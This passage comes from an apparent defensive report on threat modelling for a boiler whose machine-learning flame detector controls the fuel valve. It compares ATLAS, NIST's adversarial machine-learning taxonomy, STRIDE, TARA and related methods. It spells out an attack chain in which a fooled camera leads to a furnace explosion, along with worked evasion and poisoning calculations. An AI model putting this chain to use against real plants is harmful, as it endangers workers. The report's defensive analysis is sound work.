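Addressing other critics' objections would not necessarily correct the imbalance. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* finds gaps in ATLAS's coverage of harmful content, attacks that combine several kinds of input, and groups of agents working together. Only filling the second gap is likely to help with a boiler. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) lists other missing attacks, including one that corrupts a computer's memory. Cisco also objects that ATLAS relies on documented attacks rather than predictions of future ones, though MITRE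 accepts techniques that researchers have shown only in a laboratory.

MITRE has responded by making it easier to contribute and by publishing faster. Secure AI produced new forms and procedures for anyone to propose techniques, defences or case studies. Cunningham and Dotter add that MITRE now releases ATLAS every month and has begun publishing rapid reports on major incidents. The monthly releases create a difficulty for products that need a stable basis for approval.

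Faster releases answer only part of the objection. They shorten the delay between submission and publication, but someone still has to submit the attack. A security company gains publicity by reporting an attack on a chatbot, whereas a factory that finds tampering on its boiler has reasons to keep quiet. As with the industrial matrix, an attack's absence from ATLAS is therefore weak evidence that it is rare or difficult.

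Exercises are a better way to fill the gap than waiting for real attacks. MITRE's red team contributed the face-identification case this way, and a boiler supplier could do the same by attacking a flame camera on a test rig. The result would help every other plant with a similar model.

### Joining ATLAS to the industrial matrix

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) gives the usual advice for combining the matrices, which is to build a chain of ATLAS techniques and describe the steps around it with ATT&CK. In its example of an attack on an agent, ATLAS covers the manipulation of the agent, and ATT&CK covers the stolen passwords and the removal of data.

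That works well with ATT&CK for Enterprise, because MITRE has already matched the tactics. The references in the ATLAS data file do not lead to the industrial matrix, so the boiler's engineer has to make that connection by hand. Comparing the two lists of tactics gives this result:

| In both | Only in ATLAS | Only in ATT&CK for ICS |
|---|---|---|
| Initial Access, Execution, Persistence, Privilege Escalation, Discovery, Lateral Movement, Collection, Command and Control, Impact; also Evasion, which ATLAS calls Defense Evasion | Reconnaissance, Resource Development, Credential Access, Exfiltration, AI Model Access, AI Attack Staging | Inhibit Response Function, Impair Process Control |

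In ATLAS, Impact means damage to AI systems, their data and the business processes that use them, while in the industrial matrix it means damage to control systems and their surroundings. An attack on the boiler's model has to cause the first kind of damage before it can cause the second.

The survey *MITRE ATT&CK Applications in Cybersecurity and The Way Forward* (2025) cites a cyber threat assessment of machine-learning control systems in nuclear power plants. It also cites VATT&EK, which describes attacks on cars and railways by tactics, techniques and procedures. These works are a good starting point for engineers in those industries, who will be more familiar with the equipment. However, they are studies of single sectors and don't provide a general table for translating between ATLAS and the industrial matrix.

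For the boiler, suppose an attacker wants the flame to go out without the controller noticing. The chain starts in ATLAS and ends in ATT&CK for ICS:

| Step | Matrix | Tactic and technique | On the boiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ATLAS | Resource Development: Acquire Public AI Artifacts | The attacker obtains a published flame-recognition model and some images |
| 2 | ATLAS | AI Attack Staging: Create Proxy AI Model | The attacker trains a stand-in for the boiler's model |
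| 3 | ATLAS | AI Attack Staging: Craft Adversarial Data | The attacker finds an image that the stand-in classifies as a flame |
| 4 | ATLAS | Resource Development: Physical Countermeasures | The attacker makes an object that produces a similar image |
| 5 | ATLAS | AI Model Access: Physical Environment Access | The attacker places the object in the camera's view |
| 6 | ATLAS | Impact: Evade AI Model | The burner goes out, but the model still reports a flame |
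| 7 | **Neither** | **No technique** | **The controller keeps the fuel valve open** |
| 8 | ICS | Impact: Manipulation of View | The screen shows a flame, so the operator does not intervene |
| 9 | ICS | Impact: Damage to Property | Unburned fuel collects in the furnace and explodes |

The attacker can carry out the first four steps anywhere, and the factory would be unlikely to detect them. The fifth requires someone in the boiler house. After that, the attacker can wait for a burner to go out by itself, as burners sometimes do. Until then the boiler works normally, much as it would with a disabled safety system.

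An attacker on the control network could skip the object and forge the camera's picture. The engineer would then replace steps 4 and 5 with Remote Services and Unauthorized Message from the industrial matrix. The chain would cross between the matrices three times, and step 7 would still be missing.

The nearest column for that step is Impair Process Control, but none of its techniques fits a normal command from the correct controller. ATLAS covers the wrong flame report but not the fuel valve.

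The engineer therefore has to write step 7 from the boiler's drawings and control program. The entry should state which model output is wrong, which command follows from it, how long the command must last before it becomes dangerous, and what the other sensors would show. When the flame dies, the temperature falls, and this controller normally adds fuel when the temperature is low. If the camera output still indicated a healthy flame, an accurate thermometer would make the explosion worse. The steam pressure would also fall, so it would never reach the limit at which the safety system cuts off the fuel.

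## Starting from the ways a learning algorithm can be attacked

ATLAS lists an attack only after someone has carried it out or demonstrated it and then submitted it. Researchers in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit how models learn, can identify an attack before anyone tries it at a plant. They can study how a model calculates its output from its input and its parameters, which are numbers set during training, and work out how to manipulate that calculation.

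For example, some industrial plants use machine-learning detectors to watch their control systems for attacks, and operators often retrain these detectors on readings from the running plant. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that researchers have proposed against this retraining. The attacker imitates the signals of a corrupted sensor while operators retrain the detector, so the detector learns to treat them as normal and later misses the real attack. The boiler's retraining has the same weakness, so a similar attack belongs on the list of threats to the boiler even if no factory has reported one.

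### NIST's taxonomy and its editions

The NIST taxonomy is the US government's list of attacks on learning algorithms. Tabassi, Burns and three colleagues wrote an early draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2019); four of the five were from MITRE. NIST replaced it in 2023 with the first draft of a new series, AI 100-2, and published finished editions in January 2024 and March 2025. The draft of 9 November 2026 has a new number, SP 2400-102, and is open for comment until 18 December.

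The main change is the focus on agents. NIST has added a separate index of attacks on them, having already restructured the part on generative AI in the 2025 edition. *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025), a set of slides by the taxonomy's lead author, describes agents as relying on generative models to plan and carry out actions. The boiler's controller is not an agent in this sense, even though it moves a fuel valve. The 2025 edition is still a good basis for a model like this one, because it is the latest finished edition and the draft's abstract describes the same way of classifying attacks.

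NIST's draft also uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the 2025 edition used "AI", with the same meaning. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order on 29 September that replaced the older term. Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the new term usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Some agencies still write "AI". Existing legal definitions stay the same for now, according to Dickey in *AI by any other name?*. An engineer searching for federal guidance should try both terms.

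### Describing an attacker

The taxonomy is a set of questions about an attack. The first two, about the type of model and the stage of its life at which the attack happens, are easy to answer for the boiler. Its model is predictive, and attackers can interfere with it during training and after deployment.

The next question is what the attacker wants. Vassilev and colleagues recognise three goals for attacks on predictive models:

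- Availability breakdown: stopping people or other systems from getting timely, reliable service from the model.
- Integrity violation: making the model produce the outputs that the attacker wants.
- Privacy compromise: learning about the training data or the model itself.

Generative models have a fourth, misuse, which means getting around the restrictions that the owner has placed on the model.

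To reach a goal, an attacker needs some capability. The taxonomy lists six:

- Training data control: adding or altering training examples.
- Model control: changing the model's parameters.
- Testing data control: changing the model's inputs during use.
- Source code control: changing the learning software, including any outside libraries it relies on.
- Query access: sending inputs to the model and seeing its answers.
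- Label limit: being unable to choose the labels on the training examples. This is really a restriction, and it usually means that the attacker needs more poisoned examples.

Finally, attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, and researchers study this case mainly to test defences under the worst conditions. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing but may be able to send queries, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 of them to fool a classifier. Accepting no queries from strangers gives the boiler's controller limited protection, because an attacker can practise on a proxy model, and inputs that fool one model often fool others trained for the same task. Keeping the model secret is therefore a poor reason to remove an attack from the list.

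### The mathematics of evasion

Researchers usually treat evasion as an optimisation problem. The attacker looks for the change to the input that makes the model as wrong as possible, without exceeding a limit on the size of the change:

**maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε**

- x is the original input, a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel.
- y is the correct answer for that input.
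- θ stands for the model's parameters, which stay fixed during the attack.
- L is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. Training tries to make it small, and the attacker tries to make it large.
- δ is the attacker's change, with one number for each number in x.
- ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and ε is the largest size allowed.

The size of a change can mean the largest change to any single number, the ordinary geometric distance between the two inputs, or how many numbers have changed. The last measure suits an attacker who can reach only one of the boiler's sensors.

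A white-box attacker can calculate whether raising each input number would raise or lower the loss. The fast gradient sign method uses this to change all the numbers in a single step. Projected gradient descent takes many steps and brings the total change back within a set limit after each one.

Suppose a very simple flame classifier divides the camera picture into four regions and measures the brightness of each from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It multiplies each brightness by a weight, adds the results and subtracts 1. A score above zero means "flame". Here the burner is out, and the attacker may change each brightness by up to 0.1:

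| Region | Weight | Dead burner | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **Score** | | **−0.8 (no flame)** | **+0.2 (flame)** |

The correct answer is "no flame", so the loss grows as the score rises. The attacker brightens the regions with positive weights and darkens the others. Changing every region by ε raises the score by ε × (3 + 2 + 4 + 1), or 10ε, so any ε above 0.08 changes the answer.

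Brightening all four regions by 0.1 would raise the score by only 0.4, because the negative weights cancel part of the effect. The classifier would still report no flame. A test engineer who checked it under slightly brighter lighting would see it pass, even though a different change of the same size makes it give the wrong answer. In a real image, thousands of pixels can each contribute a little to the score, so a much smaller change to each one can be enough to cause the error.

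For this classifier, an attacker can calculate the worst possible change with simple arithmetic. A neural network is more complicated, so the attacker has to search for it. A failed search doesn't show that the network is safe, since a better search may succeed.

### Working through a real sensor

The formula lets the attacker set every pixel exactly, which is realistic for someone who has broken into the camera's connection. Someone standing in the boiler house can only put an object in front of the camera. The resulting pixels depend on distance, angle, lighting and the camera's own limitations. The attacker therefore has a different problem:

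**maximise the average of L(θ, c(x, p, t), y) over the conditions t, by choosing p from S**

Here x is the scene, p is the object and S is the set of objects that the attacker could make and put in place. Each t is one combination of distance, angle, lighting and noise, and c(x, p, t) is the picture the camera takes under those conditions. The other symbols mean the same as before. This is the expectation over transformation method from the face-identification exercise in ATLAS. "Expectation" is the mathematical word for an average.

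Noise makes the smallest changes unreliable. If it can shift each region's brightness by up to 0.05 in either direction, it can lower the score by as much as 0.5. The attack in the table would then sometimes fail, because it leaves the score at only 0.2. To succeed every time, the attacker would have to change each region by more than 0.13.

On the other hand, the change no longer needs to be small. Researchers often keep ε low so that a person looking at the picture won't notice the change, but probably no one watches the flame camera all day. Suppose the attacker uses a lamp's reflection to add 0.5 to the brightness of region 3 without changing the other regions. The score rises to 1.2, and the noise can't bring it below 0.7, so this large, visible change works better than the subtle one.

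Real attackers also seem to prefer crude methods. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that steal passwords). Its researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector's image classifier had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of optimisation. The identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, including people wearing masks or holding up pictures of someone else. Neither case involved a physical process, but both suggest that a threat list limited to tiny, calculated changes would miss the easier attacks.

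The same problem affects proofs of safety. Randomised smoothing can prove that some of a classifier's answers will stay the same under any change to the input up to a certain size. Such a proof is useful against an intruder who makes small changes to the camera's data, but it doesn't cover a lamp that changes the image by more than that limit. Many defences also make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs, so an engineer who adds one to the boiler should check that accidental errors have not become more common.

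Temperature and pressure readings give an attacker less freedom than images do. In a steam boiler the two usually rise and fall together, so a falsified temperature may not match the actual pressure. Network traffic has similar constraints, because changing one value can make the whole record impossible, and researchers have responded with attack methods that search only among possible records. Checking the boiler's temperature and pressure against each other would therefore make evasion harder but wouldn't rule it out.

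### The mathematics of poisoning

A poisoning attacker chooses training examples and lets the supplier's own training do the damage:

**choose P to maximise A(θ_P), where θ_P minimises the total loss L on D and P together, and P contains at most k examples**

D is the clean training data, P is the set of poisoned examples, and k is the largest number of them the attacker can add. Training on D and P together produces the parameters θ_P, and A measures how well the resulting model serves the attacker. This is a bilevel problem because it contains one optimisation (the supplier's training) inside another (the attacker's choice of P). It is usually harder to solve than evasion because each new choice of P changes the trained model.

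The choice of A determines the kind of poisoning. In availability poisoning, A is the model's error on all inputs. In targeted poisoning, it is the error on a few inputs the attacker has selected. In backdoor poisoning, it is the error on inputs that contain a trigger.

Suppose a simple model learns the boiler's normal steam temperature by averaging past readings, which minimises the squared error. Nine clean readings of 200°C give an average of 200°C. An attacker who wants the model to learn 220°C could add a single reading of 400°C, but a basic range check would probably reject it. Adding six readings of 250°C instead would have the same effect and look more plausible. The attacker can therefore make each false reading less extreme by adding more of them, and a filter that removes only extreme values would miss the six readings of 250°C.

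The different kinds of poisoning also need different tests. Availability poisoning usually shows up in ordinary accuracy measures because it makes the model much worse overall. A model with targeted poisoning may do well on almost everything, so the supplier could approve it after a normal acceptance test. To detect this kind of poisoning, testers would have to specifically include the dangerous conditions, such as a dead burner in a hot furnace.

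It is uncertain how much of a plant's training data an attacker would need to alter. Vassilev puts the figure at about 0.001% for generative models, which often learn from public web pages that outsiders can edit. The boiler's model learns from its own data store, so an attacker has fewer ways to reach the data. But the data set is much smaller, and dangerous events such as flame failures are rare in it, so a few altered examples could make up a large share of what the model learns about them.

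### The boiler's attack classes

The 2025 edition numbers each class of attack, so that an engineer can refer to it precisely. Evasion, for instance, is NISTAML.022. Vassilev and colleagues have acknowledged an error on a page of this index, so it is worth checking the correction before copying a number into an official document. For the boiler, the main classes are these:

| Goal | Attack class | Number | What the attacker needs | On the boiler |
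|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Data poisoning | 013 | Training data control | New versions of the model perform so badly that the operator has to run the boiler by hand |
| Availability | Energy-latency attack | 014 | Query access | Inputs that take unusually long to process delay the next fuel setting |
| Integrity | Evasion | 022 | Testing data control | The model reports a flame when the burner is out |
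| Integrity | Black-box evasion | 025 | Query access | The attacker develops a misleading image on a copy that the supplier keeps online |
| Integrity | Targeted poisoning | 024 | Training data control | The model misjudges one rare condition, such as low air at full load |
| Integrity | Backdoor poisoning | 023 | Training data control and testing data control | The model reports a flame whenever a certain lamp is in view |
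| Integrity | Model poisoning | 026 | Model control | Someone at the supplier alters the parameters so that the air stays too low |
| Privacy | Model extraction | 031 | Query access | The attacker reconstructs the model and rehearses on the copy |
| Privacy | Reconstruction, membership inference and property inference | 032–034 | Query access | The attacker learns about the boiler's past operation |

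The engineer can set some of these aside. If the model does the same amount of arithmetic for every input, an energy-latency attack probably has little effect. The last row concerns the factory's commercial secrets more than anyone's safety.

Other classes of attack are easier than they first appear. A backdoor requires an attacker to influence both the training data and the later input. On the boiler, the flame camera supplies both, because its pictures go to the controller and, as records, to the data store. A contractor who services the camera could therefore influence both without touching a computer. Working out which capabilities each attack needs, as the taxonomy requires, leads an engineer to this contractor, while MITRE's two matrices would not necessarily do so.

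### An attack class does not reveal the danger

The main objection to the taxonomy is that it leaves out the consequences of the model's output. Suppose one attacker makes the model report a flame when the burner is out, and another makes it report no flame when the burner is lit. Both are evasion attacks that violate integrity and need the same access to the camera. In the first case, fuel may collect in the furnace and explode. In the second, the factory loses its steam supply if the controller closes the fuel valve whenever the model reports no flame. The taxonomy gives the engineer no reason to treat one attack as more urgent than the other.

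It also omits the sensors, valves and people around the model, which determine whether a wrong output matters. For a boiler, this omission is more serious than most of the gaps in the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*.

Vassilev and colleagues aim to establish a common language that other standards and practice guides can use, not to fill this gap. They describe their terms as a starting point rather than a complete set, and they don't recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application. A common language is useful for the boiler because the supplier's data scientists and the factory's safety engineers may use "evasion" or "availability" to mean different things.

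The objection is therefore fair to anyone who uses the taxonomy as a complete threat list, and NIST may be making that use more tempting. Vassilev calls the taxonomy a "foundational standard" and expects the index to help companies build products that check compliance. Such a product could confirm that the boiler's supplier had considered every numbered attack, even if nobody had asked what happens to the fuel valve when the model is wrong.

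## Starting from the parts of the system

An engineer who goes through the boiler's drawings part by part finds the sensors, valves and people that NIST's taxonomy leaves out. The main argument for this method is that the resulting list describes the system the factory is building. An unusual flame detector may not resemble anything in the records of past attacks, but it is in the drawings. Unlike a list of past incidents, this list is also easy to check for gaps, because a reviewer can look for parts in the drawings that have no entry and ask why.

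Security engineers usually begin by drawing a data-flow diagram. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes its four kinds of element: external entities (people and outside systems), processes, data stores, and the data flows between them. The boiler has eight parts, which send and receive ten signals, so the engineer has 18 elements to examine before adding any people.

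### Six questions for every part

STRIDE is one of the most widely used methods for examining such a diagram. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg defined it at Microsoft, and the name is an acronym for six kinds of threat:

| Threat | What the attacker does | Property violated |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretends to be someone or something else | Authenticity |
| Tampering | Changes data or software | Integrity |
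| Repudiation | Denies an action, for example by deleting the record of it | Non-repudiation |
| Information disclosure | Obtains information without permission | Confidentiality |
| Denial of service | Uses up the resources that a service needs | Availability |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains rights that they should not have | Authorisation |

Asking about all six threats for each of the boiler's 18 elements makes 108 questions. STRIDE has a mapping that pairs each kind of element with the threats that make sense for it, so the engineer can skip some of them. The main entries are these:

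| Element | Kind of threat | Threat to the boiler |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature and pressure sensors | Tampering | Someone adjusts the thermometer to read low, and the controller adds fuel |
| Flame camera | Spoofing | An object in view passes for a flame |
| Images to the controller | Tampering | An intruder alters the pictures on the way |
| Controller | Elevation of privilege | An account meant only for reading the status gains the right to replace the model |
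| Controller | Denial of service | Other software takes up the processor, and the fuel settings arrive late |
| Settings to the valve and damper | Spoofing | A false command in the controller's name closes the damper |
| Fuel valve | Denial of service | A flood of messages keeps the valve from acting on a new setting |
| Operator's screen | Tampering | The screen shows a flame after the burner has gone out |
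| Switch to manual control | Denial of service | The operator's command never reaches the controller |
| Data store | Tampering | Altered readings teach the next version of the model a wrong temperature |
| Data store | Information disclosure | Someone copies the flame images to rehearse an attack |
| Supplier's training computer | Tampering | Someone relabels pictures of a dead burner as "flame" |
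| New versions of the model | Spoofing | Someone poses as the supplier and sends a harmful version |
| Safety system | Repudiation | A technician raises the pressure limit and deletes the record |
| Command to shut off the fuel | Denial of service | The command does not reach the valve |

Many of these threats also appeared in the lists built from MITRE's matrices and NIST's taxonomy, but the blocked switch to manual control and the deleted record did not. Deleting a record causes no harm by itself, but the next shift would keep relying on a pressure limit without knowing it had changed.

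The exercise needs people with different knowledge. *SecMLOps* (2026) describes such an exercise for a pedestrian-detection system. A solution architect mapped the data flows, a data scientist identified the model's weaknesses, and a security engineer led the discussion. They noted that tampering with images from one outside source could cause errors during both training and use. STRIDE alone would not necessarily have led them to ask about training, because it was designed for ordinary software.

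### STRIDE-AI

*Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) adapts the method to machine learning. It replaces the parts in the diagram with a more detailed list of assets: data, models, people, processes, tools, and artefacts such as hardware designs. The list has several entries for data, including raw data, labelled data, and the validation data that developers use to decide when to stop training.

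For each asset, the analyst borrows a safety technique called failure mode and effects analysis, writing down what the asset is supposed to do, how it could fail, and which security property the failure would violate. Each property corresponds to one STRIDE threat. For example, labelled data fails if enough labels are wrong, so it needs authenticity and integrity, and the threats to it are spoofing and tampering.

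Some of the properties have new definitions. For example, a model is available only if its outputs are useful and clearly different from random noise. A boiler controller that responds on time but with useless settings has therefore suffered a denial of service.

Mauri and Damiani tried the method on a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power plants. Cards at the plants sign the sensor data, so the analyst could rule out an attacker adding false data from outside. But the company attached the labels later, on its own platform, so the signatures did not protect them. The boiler could have the same weakness. Signing the camera's pictures would make forgeries detectable, but someone at the supplier could still relabel genuine pictures.

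They also found that someone with access to the computer could slow the model down by making it run without its graphics processor, so that its predictions arrived out of date. This attack slows the computer rather than giving the model more arithmetic to do. Delay should therefore be on the list of threats, even if an engineer has ruled out energy-latency attacks because the boiler's model does the same arithmetic for every input.

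Mauri and Damiani acknowledge that nobody can list every failure of a machine-learning system on the first attempt, and they tell analysts to keep updating the list. A full grid therefore shows that someone considered every part, but not that they found every threat.

A different framework with the same name, *STRIDE-AI* (2026), is for generative AI. It treats elevation of privilege as jailbreaking, which means bypassing a model's restrictions. The boiler's model has no such restrictions.

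### Marking the targets in an autonomous reactor

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government nuclear energy laboratory, developed a method for reactors that will run for periods without human operators. In *Cyber Attack and Defense Use Cases for Autonomous and Remote Operations*, Spirito, Zhang and colleagues (2021) start from a plain description of the system, write "(target)" after everything an attacker might try to subvert, and collect the marked items in a list. Their example is a fictional reactor whose software detects events, predicts what will happen, chooses a strategy and carries it out.

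| Kind of target | Fictional reactor | Boiler |
|---|---|---|
| Processes | Decision loop; quarterly strategy update | Retraining; acceptance of new versions |
| Algorithms | Event classifiers; strategy generator | The model; the learning algorithm |
| Data | Instrument readings and their database | Readings, images and labels |
| Tools | TensorFlow, Keras and Python | The supplier's training software |
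| Suppliers | The company that writes the algorithms | The model's supplier; the camera's service company |
| People | The company's experts; the reactor's designers | Data scientists; the contractor who services the camera |
| Interfaces | Connections to instruments and controls | The connection for new versions |

Spirito and colleagues analyse each target in three phases, asking how someone could subvert it, what skills and resources the attacker would need, and which defences would help. They estimate that an attacker targeting the development software would need at least two months of funding and access to specialists in reactor systems and machine learning.

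Their machine-learning use case covers six attacks:

- **Poisoning:** false sensor data reaches the model that classifies events.
- **Trojaning:** an attacker retrains a model so that a chosen input makes it label a critical event as harmless.
- **Backdooring:** a hidden response survives when the owner retrains the model.
- **Evasion:** an intruder with a stolen identity card gets past face recognition.
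- **Inference:** an insider queries the working model to learn which features it relies on.
- **Adversarial reprogramming:** a thief manipulates the video from a surveillance camera so that its model raises no alarm.

For the attack on sensor data, they compare three places to interfere: the field devices, the software that receives their data, and the chip that runs the model. They think the receiving software is probably a better target than the devices, because one break-in gives access to all the data. The chip would probably cost the most to attack. This comparison tells the engineer where to put a defence, which the name of an attack class cannot do. (NIST would call this attack evasion, not poisoning.)

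The use case was a desk exercise, without tests. A 2023 follow-up, *Cyber threat assessment of machine learning driven autonomous control systems*, describes attacks on a testbed that imitated a reactor's controls. The researchers compared a conventional machine-learning design with one that used automated tools, and found neither more secure. They tested the designs, not the marking method, so the result helps little in judging how many threats the method finds.

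### TARA, from asset to risk

Threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) is the procedure in ISO/SAE 21434, the security standard for road vehicles. United Nations rules require a risk assessment before a new type of vehicle can be approved, and they list threats that the assessment must consider. Nothing obliges the boiler's owner to use TARA, but the procedure is worth borrowing because it produces a number for each threat.

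Marques, Villela and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*, go through an example from the standard about a car's headlamps. The same steps work for the boiler:

| Step | Headlamps | Boiler |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Asset and the property to protect | Integrity of the signal that switches the lamps | Integrity of the flame camera's images |
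| 2. Damage scenario | The lamps go out at night and the car hits a tree | The burner goes out, fuel keeps flowing, and an explosion kills someone |
| 3. Threat scenario | A false signal switches the lamps off | A false image makes the model report a flame |
| 4. Attack paths | An attacker takes over the navigation unit by Bluetooth and sends the signal from there | A contractor puts an object in view, or an intruder forges the images over the network |
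| 5. Attack feasibility | Medium | Medium |
| 6. Impact | Severe | Severe |
| 7. Risk, from 1 to 5 | 4 | 4 |

The standard leaves the choice of rating method to the manufacturer. One of its examples adds up points for five factors, and more points mean a harder attack. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, reproduce the values. The last two columns apply them to the boiler:

| Factor | Points | Object in view | Forged images |
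|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17; longer 19 | A month: 4 | A month: 4 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 | Restricted: 3 | Confidential: 7 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 |
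| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| **Total** | | **14** | **21** |

A total of 0–13 means high feasibility, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low, and 25 or more very low.

The contractor has a month to make the object and test it on a stand-in for the model. A bright lamp may be enough, so the attack does not need an expert. The contractor has to know where the camera points and can reach the camera only during service visits. The intruder needs more skill and has to know the layout of the control network, which the factory keeps confidential. When several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the standard's example takes the most feasible one, so the threat rates medium.

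Impact has four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. The standard covers harm to road users, so the engineer has to substitute the people in and around the boiler house. An explosion could kill them, which makes the safety impact severe.

The standard's example matrix then gives the risk:

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | **4** | 5 |
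| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The owner can now avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk. Suppose the owner adds an ultraviolet flame detector and the controller shuts off the fuel whenever the detector and camera disagree. Fooling both might take an expert (6) with specialised equipment (4). The total rises from 14 to 21, so both paths are now low and the risk falls to 3.

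These scores are judgements, and analysts dispute them. The original total of 14 is just inside the medium range, so if a contractor needed a week instead of a month, the total would fall to 11 and the rating would change to high. The rating also depends on the method chosen, because two of the standard's three example methods rate any attack that needs physical access as very low.

### Attack patterns and hardware

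Neither STRIDE nor TARA lists specific attacks. Marques and colleagues try to fill this gap with CAPEC, MITRE's catalogue of more than 500 attack patterns. They link each pattern to a STRIDE category, so an analyst who has identified a spoofing threat can look up ways to carry it out. They also take the feasibility and impact ratings from the catalogue.

They tested this on two threats to the headlamps. For a denial-of-service attack, they got a risk value of 2, the same as in the standard's example. For the false signal that switches off the lamps, they got 3 instead of the standard's 4, and they suggest that 3 may be more realistic.

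That is doubtful, because their impact rating comes from the typical severity of a Bluetooth attack, not the severity of a car hitting a tree. Their feasibility formula also seems backwards. It adds points for likelihood and for the skill required, and a higher total means a more feasible attack, so needing more skill makes an attack look easier. If low skill earned the most points, the denial-of-service attack would score 3 and neither result would match. The catalogue is useful for finding attack paths, but the boiler's engineer should take the impact from the list of accidents.

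Breier and Hou add attacks on a vehicle's chips. An attacker may infer secrets from a chip's power consumption, disturb the chip so that it makes errors, or use a test connection that the manufacturer left open. Neural networks are a small part of their subject, but they cite research showing that power measurements and deliberately caused errors can both reveal a network's parameters. Someone who bought a second-hand controller of the same type as the boiler's could try these attacks at home with no time limit, and might obtain a copy of the model without going near the factory or the supplier.

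Breier and Hou examined ten published attacks on vehicle components. Seven used a debugging, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update function, and four targeted a cryptographic calculation. The engineer should therefore probably check the controller's maintenance ports before paying for laboratory tests. None of the ten attacks targeted a neural network, so they are only indirect evidence about the boiler's model.

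### Letting language models do the analysis

TARA takes a lot of skilled work, and each change to the system can require more of it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security*, present DefenseWeaver, which does much of it with language models. Its users describe the components and connections and state the threat scenarios. The software then works in this order:

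1. It finds every route from a possible entry point to the target, and splits the routes into single components with their connections.
2. One language-model agent works out how someone could attack each component, and draws a small attack tree. An attack tree breaks a goal down into steps, and shows which steps an attacker needs together and which are alternatives.
3. Another agent joins the small trees into a complete one, and sends back any that do not fit.
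4. A third agent scores each step on the five factors and rates the impact.

DefenseWeaver scores a whole path by taking the highest value of each factor among its steps. This can make a long attack look too easy, because two steps that take a month each count as one month.

In four vehicle projects, DefenseWeaver found 11 attack paths that penetration testers confirmed and the manufacturers or suppliers fixed. Yang and colleagues compared its attack trees with those of human experts for the same projects, as well as a drone and a marine navigation system. DefenseWeaver's trees scored 105% higher than the experts' for novelty and about 44% higher for matching the actual configuration, but slightly worse for repetition. Companies including Xiaomi have used it to generate more than 8,200 attack trees.

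The confirmed paths are the best evidence because testers carried them out on real products. They show that the software can find genuine threats, but not how many it missed. The trials with the drone and the navigation system suggest that it could also work on a boiler if someone described the boiler in enough detail.

### Long lists, and harm between the parts

Faster analysis also makes it easier to produce more entries than anyone can deal with. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues studied a small company's system for processing emails and writing market reports. Its diagram had 46 elements, which would make up to 276 STRIDE questions. The researchers narrowed their analysis to the processes that used language models. Czekster (2025) warns in *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues* that a threat model may be obsolete by the time someone finishes updating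 it. Trials with human analysts have found that STRIDE takes a long time and still misses threats.

Practitioners reply that teams don't have to treat every entry equally. Yang and colleagues report risk ratings for 101 threat scenarios on one simplified vehicle network. Of these, 20 scored 4 or 5, and 17 scored 3. A team could test those 37 first and leave the other 64 until later.

Another way to shorten the work, from Breier and Hou, is to put off analysing an attack path if another path can cause all the same damage and is no harder on any of the five factors. For example, if anyone can copy the boiler's model through an open maintenance port, there is little point in studying whether an attacker could reconstruct it from the chip's power consumption. The owner should close the port first and then analyse the harder attack.

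Ranking deals well with a long list of threats, but some harm comes from how parts work together and may never be listed. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three AI-specific methods to the company's system and compared the results with OWASP's top ten risks for language models. None of the three found threats from the software supply chain, from giving a model too much power to act, or from passing on its output without proper checks. The study covered one office system, but unchecked output is also a danger in the boiler, where a false flame report can keep the fuel valve open.

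The Idaho method would probably have included the supply chain, since it marks suppliers and tools as targets. However, Spirito and colleagues put the control systems and actuators outside the scope of their example, so it stops just before the command takes physical effect. They suggest combining the method with a safety assessment. They also tell defenders to "Stop thinking in lists!" and to think in graphs, as they argue attackers do.

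TARA is better suited than STRIDE because the team describes the damage before looking for attacks. But the team usually derives each damage scenario from one asset and one property of that asset, which can miss the role of the boiler's thermometer. Nobody has tampered with the thermometer, so the engineer has no threat to score, even though its accurate readings make a false flame report more dangerous.

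## Starting from the accidents to be prevented

The boiler has only four worst accidents, but the lists so far contain dozens of attacks, and researchers keep finding more. Safety engineers therefore start from the accidents and work back to the commands that could cause them. For the furnace explosion, the engineer asks why the controller would send fuel into an unlit furnace, and considers the thermometer as well as the camera as possible causes.

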